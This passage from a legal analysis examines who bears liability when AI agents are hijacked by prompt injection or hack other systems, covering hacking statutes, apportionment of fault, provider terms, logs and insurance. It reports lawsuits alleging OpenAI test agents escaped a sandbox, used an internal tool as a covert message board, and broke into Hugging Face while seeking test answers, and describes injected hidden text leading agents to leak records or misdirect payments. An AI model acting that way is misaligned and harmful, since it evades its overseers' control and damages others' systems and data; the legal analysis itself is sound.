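Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose agent hacked somebody could plead ignorance, because by later incidents companies know what their agents can do. That is a good argument that a later company was reckless, which usually means it consciously took a substantial and unjustifiable risk, but a weaker argument that it acted knowingly. For example, a company that digs a long tunnel may be almost certain that a worker will die, but the law does not treat it as having knowingly killed that worker.

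General warnings about prompt injection would rarely prove that a deployer was reckless, because careful deployers have read them too. An earlier hijacking of the same agent would be stronger evidence. Suppose a deployer learned in March that injected text had made its agent use a password it happened to find. If the deployer left the agent running with the same permissions and the same thing happened in May, a court could well find the deployer reckless.

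Even so, proof of recklessness does little to help prosecutors under present hacking law. Under § 1030(a)(5)(B), recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access must still be intentional. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but only if they know their act is unauthorised. Recklessness may matter more in a civil case, where it can support punitive damages, as McDonald's knowledge of the earlier hoax calls did in *Ogborn*.

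Wilful blindness may substitute for knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoid learning it. A firm that switched off its logs after the March incident to avoid seeing another could meet that test, but a firm that never got round to reading its logs would not.

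A deployer's position also changes if it discovers its agent in the customer's server and lets it carry on, because it then knows about the intrusion. The customer can help to show that the firm knew by writing to it. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the CFAA when it kept accessing Facebook's computers after receiving a cease-and-desist letter.

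### What the owner of the invaded system can claim

The CFAA lets victims sue only someone who violated the statute, and usually only if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. Congress also excluded claims for the negligent design of software. Under the CFAA, the customer could therefore sue the injector, if the injector could be found, but not a firm that was merely careless.

California's computer crime statute, Penal Code § 502, also gives the owner a civil claim. It applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. The word "causes" fits a deployer's role well, but the "knowingly" requirement raises the same problem as before.

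An older tort, trespass to chattels, covers interference with movable property. It too requires an intentional act. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California also required the interference to damage the computer or impair its functioning, which copying a database may not do.

The machine owners in the package case also face the objection that they installed the update themselves. In a 2010 decision about iPhone updates, a federal judge in California thought voluntary installation counted against a claim of unauthorised access. The owners would reply that they agreed to receive the firm's software, not a stranger's.

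Most owners are left with a negligence claim, in which the cost of investigating an intrusion may count as purely financial loss. Unlike a stranger, the customer whose server the agent entered can also sue in contract if the firm had promised to protect its password.

### The suits over the Hugging Face intrusion

Two pending cases could clarify what a company "knowingly" causes when its agent hacks another system. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026), OpenAI later said the agents had been looking for answers to their test tasks.

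Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out LASST's account. LASST says OpenAI tested the agents without the filters meant to stop models from attempting high-risk hacking. The agents turned an internal software tool into a covert message board and used a flaw in it to reach the internet. OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. On 10 and 11 July, agents used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's systems. LASST puts the number of agents at about 700.

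LASST alleges that OpenAI violated § 502 by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers or causing others to access them, by taking or using data, and by introducing a "computer contaminant". In *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, Lotz (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI's employees or officers acted "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". LASST also relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy.

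Because LASST does not own the computers, it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes. It must still show that it lost money or property. LASST points to the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and others on the incident. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the Supreme Court of California accepted diverted staff time as a sufficient loss, provided the organisation did not spend that time on the lawsuit. LASST is seeking injunctions and legal fees but no damages. OpenAI called the intrusion serious but said the suit was "completely without merit".

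California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. The state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance (an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the general public). According to EconoTimes, the state alleges 17,600 actions against Hugging Face and says OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026).

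The state wants an order ending the alleged nuisance, the return of money, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The penalties would total $200,000 if each of 80 losses of control counted as a violation, or $44 million if each of 17,600 separate actions did. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company had strengthened its safeguards. No court had ruled on the state's allegations by 17 November, and coverage of LASST's case has not gone beyond its filing.

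Published accounts of the two complaints describe agents that OpenAI itself set to work, and mention no outsider injecting instructions. So neither case is likely to settle whether a deployer can shift responsibility to an outsider who redirects its agent.

Deployers could still learn a good deal from the cases about what counts as acting knowingly. If a court finds that OpenAI knowingly caused the July intrusion because it resumed testing after discovering an escape, a deployer that restarts a hijacked agent without changing its permissions will face the same argument. The court may also have to decide how far AB 316 helps LASST, which must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

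The nuisance claim could reach further because it does not depend on a hacking offence. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court largely upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. California would have to persuade the court that running unsafe agents endangers internet users in a comparable way. That argument is unlikely to succeed against a clinic with one assistant, but it is more plausible against a company that keeps thousands of hijackable agents online after repeated intrusions. Even if OpenAI lost, most deployers could distinguish their own cases because, unlike OpenAI, they do not run agents with safeguards against hacking removed.

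### The Senate proposal

Some US senators want to change the mental element. At a subcommittee hearing on 30 September, Paul Ohm said that any detailed report on OpenAI's summer incidents would read like an indictment containing a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

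Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs the subcommittee, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the next day. Roll Call describes Hawley's plan as making AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The account by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, differs slightly. It describes amendments to the CFAA that would create criminal and civil liability for two groups:

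- operators who know that their agent will recklessly cause hacking damage or loss; and
- developers who fail to take reasonable safeguards against hacking, if they knew or should have known that their agent was capable of it.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against both groups.

A deployer would presumably be an operator, so its guilt could depend on which of the two accounts is correct. If reckless deployment is enough, the software firm that ignored the March hijacking could be guilty after the one in May. If the firm must know that the agent will cause damage, it could reply that it knew only of a risk. Developers would face a stricter test, because "should have known" is the language of negligence, an unusually low threshold for a serious crime. A company that built its own agent could face both tests.

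The proposal would also change the customer's position, because a careless developer could be liable for an intrusion under the CFAA itself. Congress would have to reconcile that liability with the statute's exclusion of negligent software design. Neither account deals specifically with injection, so a deployer could still argue that the outsider caused the damage, not the deployer's own recklessness.

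*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill, but Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, used the word "announced". If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress.

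## How the loss is shared among deployer, model provider, user and insurer

A deployer that loses in court will try to recover part of what it owes from others. Because the injector cannot be traced, the deployer can turn only to the model provider, the user and its own insurer. How much each pays depends partly on tort law and partly on contracts the deployer signed before the incident.

### Joint, several and comparative liability

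Under joint and several liability, a claimant can collect the whole loss from any one wrongdoer, whereas under several liability each wrongdoer pays only its own share. Justia's *Restricting or Eliminating Joint-and-Several Liability* notes that many US states have abolished joint and several liability in some or all circumstances. White and Williams' *Joint and Several Liability By State* (2020) lists Alabama as a joint and several liability state, and Alaska and Arizona as several liability states.

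Under comparative fault, a judge or jury assigns each person who contributed to the harm a percentage of the fault. A wrongdoer who has paid more than its percentage can usually claim the excess from the others, a right called contribution, but this is worth little if the others have no money. Kennedys' *The consequences of being even 1% liable* warns that many defendants wrongly believe they can never owe more than their own percentage.

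English law makes wrongdoers who cause the same damage each liable for all of it. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 then lets the one who paid recover from the others whatever a court finds "just and equitable". Article 82 of the GDPR works in a similar way for controllers and processors that share responsibility for a breach. The risk that patients will go unpaid because whoever injected the instructions has vanished therefore arises mainly in the United States.

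### The records case with an $80,000 loss

Suppose the clinic's leak causes $80,000 in harm, and a jury assigns 70% of the fault to the injector, 20% to the clinic and 10% to the model provider.

| Rule | Clinic pays | Provider pays | Patients go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, provider contributes its own 10% | $72,000 | $8,000 | $0 |
| Joint and several, missing share divided between the two companies | $53,333 | $26,667 | $0 |
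| Several | $16,000 | $8,000 | $56,000 |
| Several, but clinic also answers for the injector | $72,000 | $8,000 | $0 |

Under the joint rule, the patients would probably collect all $80,000 from the clinic and leave it to pursue the provider. Some states divide an uncollectable share among the remaining wrongdoers in proportion to their fault, so the clinic would bear twice as much of that share as the provider. Under the several rule, a patient who suffered $40 of harm would receive $12.

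The clinic and the provider would also argue about their own percentages of fault. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, in litigation over a data breach at the restaurant chain Sonic, described how hackers used a login that Sonic had issued to a supplier. Sonic had left the supplier's remote access permanently on, and the theft went undetected for more than six months. A jury dividing fault in the records case would hear similar evidence, with the provider blaming the clinic's permissions and the clinic blaming the model.

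### Making the deployer pay the injector's share

The last row of the table applies § 14 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000). Under that section, anyone who is liable for failing to protect another person from "the specific risk of an intentional tort" must pay the intentional wrongdoer's share as well as their own. The clinic fits this description if its carelessness was letting strangers' tickets reach patient files. The patients could try the same argument against the provider, which might then also be liable for the injector's 70%.

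The case for the rule is that a jury will nearly always blame a criminal more than a careless business. If the business can subtract the criminal's percentage, it pays least when the danger it ignored was worst. *The End Game of Tort Reform* (Bublick, 2003) argues that such comparisons can effectively repeal the duty to protect people from crime. In *Brandon v. County of Richardson*, a Nebraska sheriff's office made no effort to arrest two rapists after their victim reported them, and they murdered the victim within the week. The trial judge assigned the murderers 85% of an $80,000 award for non-economic harm. The Nebraska Supreme Court reversed that division because the state's statute did not allow courts to compare careless wrongdoers with intentional ones.

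The argument against § 14 is that a clinic found 20% at fault would pay 90% of the loss. Indiana's Supreme Court rejected § 14 in 2013 in *Santelli v. Rahmatullah*, a case that somewhat resembles a prompt injection. According to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, a motel owner hired a maintenance man without asking about his criminal history and gave him a master keycard. The man walked off the job after two days, and the owner neither took back the card nor deactivated it. The man later robbed and murdered a guest, although nobody proved that he had used the card to get in. The jury put the loss at $2.07 million and assigned 97% of the fault to the murderer, 2% to the owner and 1% to the guest, which left the guest's estate with $41,400.

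The court held that Indiana's statute required the jury to consider the murderer's fault and did not allow joint liability. But it upheld an order for a new trial on the percentages of fault, and noted that a jury may assign more fault to a careless business than to the criminal. In a state like Indiana, the clinic's patients could likewise argue that the clinic was more at fault than the injector, who would have had no opportunity if the clinic had not given its assistant every file.

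The court found similar limits on joint liability in Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota. In *Graves v. North Eastern Services, Inc*, Utah's Supreme Court also let juries assign fault to intentional wrongdoers. Courts in Kansas, Florida and Tennessee have refused to let a careless defendant reduce its share by pointing to a crime it should have guarded against. Florida's legislature changed that in 2023 for owners sued over crimes on their property, but the change does not mention other defendants. An injector's anonymity may not help the patients either. In an Arizona case that Bublick cites, the court compared a bar's negligence with the fault of an unidentified attacker.

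Lewis Brisbois' *Applications of Joint & Several Liability in CA Personal Injury Lawsuits* explains that under California's Proposition 51, each defendant pays only its own percentage of non-economic harm, such as distress, but liability for economic loss remains joint. If the patients had lost $30,000 to fraud and suffered $50,000 of distress, the clinic would owe the full $30,000 plus its 20% share of the $50,000, or $40,000 in all. Proposition 51 applies to personal injury, property damage and wrongful death, so the patients could dispute whether it covers a leak of records.

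### Whether the user pays

In the records case, the person who submitted the ticket is both the user, because they gave the assistant its task, and the injector. In the invoice case, the user might be an accounts clerk who approved the payment without reading it. English law allows an employer to recover losses from a careless employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), an insurer used that right against a lorry driver who had reversed into a colleague. British insurers later agreed to bring such claims only in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct, and few clerks could repay $80,000 anyway.

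### What model providers' terms leave with the deployer

The clinic's claim against its provider also depends on their contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood on 23 November 2026, limit each side's liability, even for negligence and strict product liability, to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A clinic that had paid $6,000 in that period could recover no more than $6,000 of the provider's $8,000 share. It might recover nothing, because the terms also exclude consequential loss, which the provider would say includes compensation owed to patients.

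OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement, since replaced by a January 2026 version, had a similar 12-month cap but lifted it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. OpenAI also warranted in that agreement that the services would match its documentation. A deployer could rely on such a warranty if the documentation promised a safeguard that did not exist, but not if it merely described a safeguard that sometimes fails.

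In both contracts, each side gives the other an indemnity, a promise to cover the other's liability to third parties. The providers' promises cover intellectual property claims and would not help with leaked records or stolen money. The customers' promises are wider. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to the inputs or other data they provide, and OpenAI's had to cover claims related to their applications and content.

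These clauses could reverse the result in the table. Hidden text in a support ticket reaches the model as part of the clinic's input, and the patient files are the clinic's data. If the patients sued Anthropic and won $8,000, Anthropic could demand that the clinic reimburse it, and the 12-month cap does not apply to indemnities. The clinic would then bear the whole $80,000 in a state with joint liability. The clinic could respond that the indemnity excludes claims arising from Anthropic's own violations of law. California law governs the contract for US customers, and California courts usually don't apply an indemnity to the protected party's own active negligence unless the wording clearly covers it.

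Neither company's liability clauses mention prompt injection. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, address agents in general. Customers decide what access and authority to give an agent and are responsible for the actions it takes on their behalf. They must set appropriate limits, review its actions and communications, and report payment errors promptly to their bank. A manufacturer that accepted these terms would struggle to convince an arbitrator that it had relied on OpenAI to stop a bad payment. The supplier's lawyers could also cite the terms as evidence that the manufacturer knew about these precautions.

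Deployers have even less protection when they use unfinished products. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability for test versions to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is lower. Google Cloud's *Service terms* cap liability for previews at $25,000 and tell customers not to use previews to process personal data. Ignoring that instruction by connecting a preview feature to patient files would count against a clinic in a negligence claim or a contract dispute.

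A large hospital group might negotiate better terms, but a small clinic usually cannot. IMDA's working group expected parties with little bargaining power to accept most of the risk. It suggested studying simpler dispute procedures, legal presumptions and rules for particular sectors.

### When the terms fail

A contract ordinarily binds only those who made it. The cap in the provider's terms therefore limits what the clinic can recover from the provider, but not what the patients can claim, because the patients never accepted those terms.

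Consumers who run their own agents also accept terms, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for all inputs and for the actions Claude takes. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* give consumers in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK a separate contract. In the EU, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a similar test, and it also stops a business from excluding its duty to provide a service with reasonable care. If hidden text on a web page makes a consumer's shopping agent pay a thief, a term that puts the entire loss on the consumer, who could not see the text, looks vulnerable under either test. Even if the term fails, the consumer would still have to show that the provider had broken a duty.

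To avoid a contract term, US consumers must usually argue that it is unconscionable, meaning that the term is so one-sided, and the process of agreeing to it so unfair, that a court should not enforce it.

Business customers have fewer ways to escape a provider's limits on liability. California's Supreme Court confirmed in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that a company cannot limit its liability for wilful injury, but a provider rarely acts wilfully in a prompt injection. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires many limits in standard business contracts to be reasonable. An English clinic using Anthropic's services could not easily rely on the Act, because Irish law governs Anthropic's contract with UK customers.

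### Logs as evidence

All of these calculations assume that the clinic can prove there was an injector. For that, it needs the original ticket, including any text not visible on screen, and the full logs that David C recommends keeping, with a record of where each part of the model's input came from. The clinic can then show that the order to send the files appeared first in the ticket and nowhere in its own instructions. Running the ticket through the assistant again is weaker evidence, because the assistant may respond differently and the provider may have changed the model.

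*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) would make this log the main evidence for dividing responsibility. A court would look for the point where the agent departed from the task its user had authorised. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos, and overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The log would show that he had authorised the outreach but not the payment. In an injection case, the clinic must also show that an outsider prompted the departure.

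The deployer may be the only party with a full record. Anthropic's service terms allow it to keep inputs and outputs from certain models for safety reviews, even for customers who have a zero-retention agreement. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* documentation from September 2025 describes prompt logging for only some customers, who can apply for an exemption. Even a provider that stores every input and output has only what passed through its model, so it will not know whether the message left the clinic's mail server or who approved it.

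Missing logs can cost a deployer more than the precautions those logs would have recorded. A defendant that blames an absent wrongdoer generally has to prove that person's fault. If the clinic cannot, the jury will divide the loss between the clinic and the provider alone. With the same two-to-one ratio, the clinic's share under several liability rises from $16,000 to $53,333. If nothing shows that the model misbehaved, the provider may avoid liability too, and the clinic would then owe the full loss.

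A US federal court can also penalise a party that loses electronic records after it should have expected a lawsuit. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records, the judge may tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable. Careless loss can lead only to milder measures, and only if it harms the other side's case. A clinic that routinely deleted its logs after 30 days, before anyone noticed the leak, would probably face no penalty under the rule, but it would still lack the proof it needed.

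### Insurance for stolen payments

The manufacturer in the invoice case would claim first on its crime insurance, which often covers "computer fraud". US appeals courts disagree about whether that includes payments that a fraudster tricks employees into making.

In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), a thief altered emails so that they appeared to come from the company's president, and staff wired about $4.8 million. The Second Circuit held that the insurer had to pay because the thief had manipulated the email system and the employees' part in sending the money did not make the loss indirect. A week later, in *American Tooling v. Travelers*, the Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion about roughly $834,000 that a manufacturer had sent to someone impersonating a supplier.

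The Fifth Circuit had reached the opposite result in *Apache v. Great American* (2016). A caller posing as a supplier asked Apache, an oil company, to change the supplier's bank details, and followed up with an email attaching a forged letter. An employee rang the number on the letter to check it, and Apache then paid about $7 million to the wrong account. It recovered most of the money and claimed the remaining $2.4 million or so from its insurer, Great American. The court thought the email was incidental to a fraud that had worked because Apache failed to investigate properly.

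An injected payment is closer to *Medidata*, because the hidden text acts on the manufacturer's software and can cause the loss without any employee's involvement. The insurer's better argument comes from *Universal American v. National Union* (2015), in which New York's highest court considered cover for the "fraudulent entry" of data. The court held that the phrase meant hacking, not false claims submitted by authorised users. Anyone may send the manufacturer an invoice, so an insurer could argue that the injector had permission to enter the data.

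Policy wording written for people can also change what is insured when an agent does the work. In *American Tooling*, Travelers relied on an exclusion for data entered by a "natural person" with authority to use the system. That exclusion would not apply to data entered by a payment agent, because the agent is not a natural person. But many insurers sell separate cover for social engineering fraud, often with a lower limit, and it commonly requires that somebody deceived an employee. The manufacturer's agent is not an employee either, so the manufacturer could lose cover it had paid for by replacing its clerk with an agent.

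### Insurance for leaks and for AI

The clinic would rely on cyber insurance, which usually pays for notifying patients, defending claims and compensating those affected. Many policies pay only if there was unauthorised access or a security failure. The clinic would argue that an outsider obtained files without permission, while the insurer could reply that the assistant had permission to open them. The software firm in the package case would need professional liability cover for technology companies, because general liability policies commonly exclude damage to electronic data.

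In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li explains from an actuary's perspective why agents are hard to insure. The risk is difficult to price because agents leave thin audit trails and do not behave the same way each time. One mistake can also fall under several policies. For example, an agent that discloses client information to another company's agent can trigger both cyber and professional cover.

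Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which drafts standard forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. The widest removes cover for injury and property damage arising out of generative AI. If the tampered update in the package case shut down hospital equipment, a firm with that exclusion could be uninsured for the most serious claims. W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies. It covers the use of AI by any person or entity, so it would apply even if a vendor ran the agent.

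Other companies sell cover specifically for AI. The cyber insurer Coalition offers an endorsement that treats a security failure caused by AI as an insured event, which suits the records case well. Armilla, working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 for AI that performs worse than expected. This policy suits an injection less well, because a model can be just as vulnerable when the clinic buys it as on the day of the leak. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company ties its cover to a standard that includes tests against hostile inputs, so a deployer must show some precautions to buy the policy.

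An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the policyholder's rights against others, but it gets no better rights than the policyholder had. If the clinic's contract limited its recovery from the model provider to $6,000, that limit binds the insurer too.
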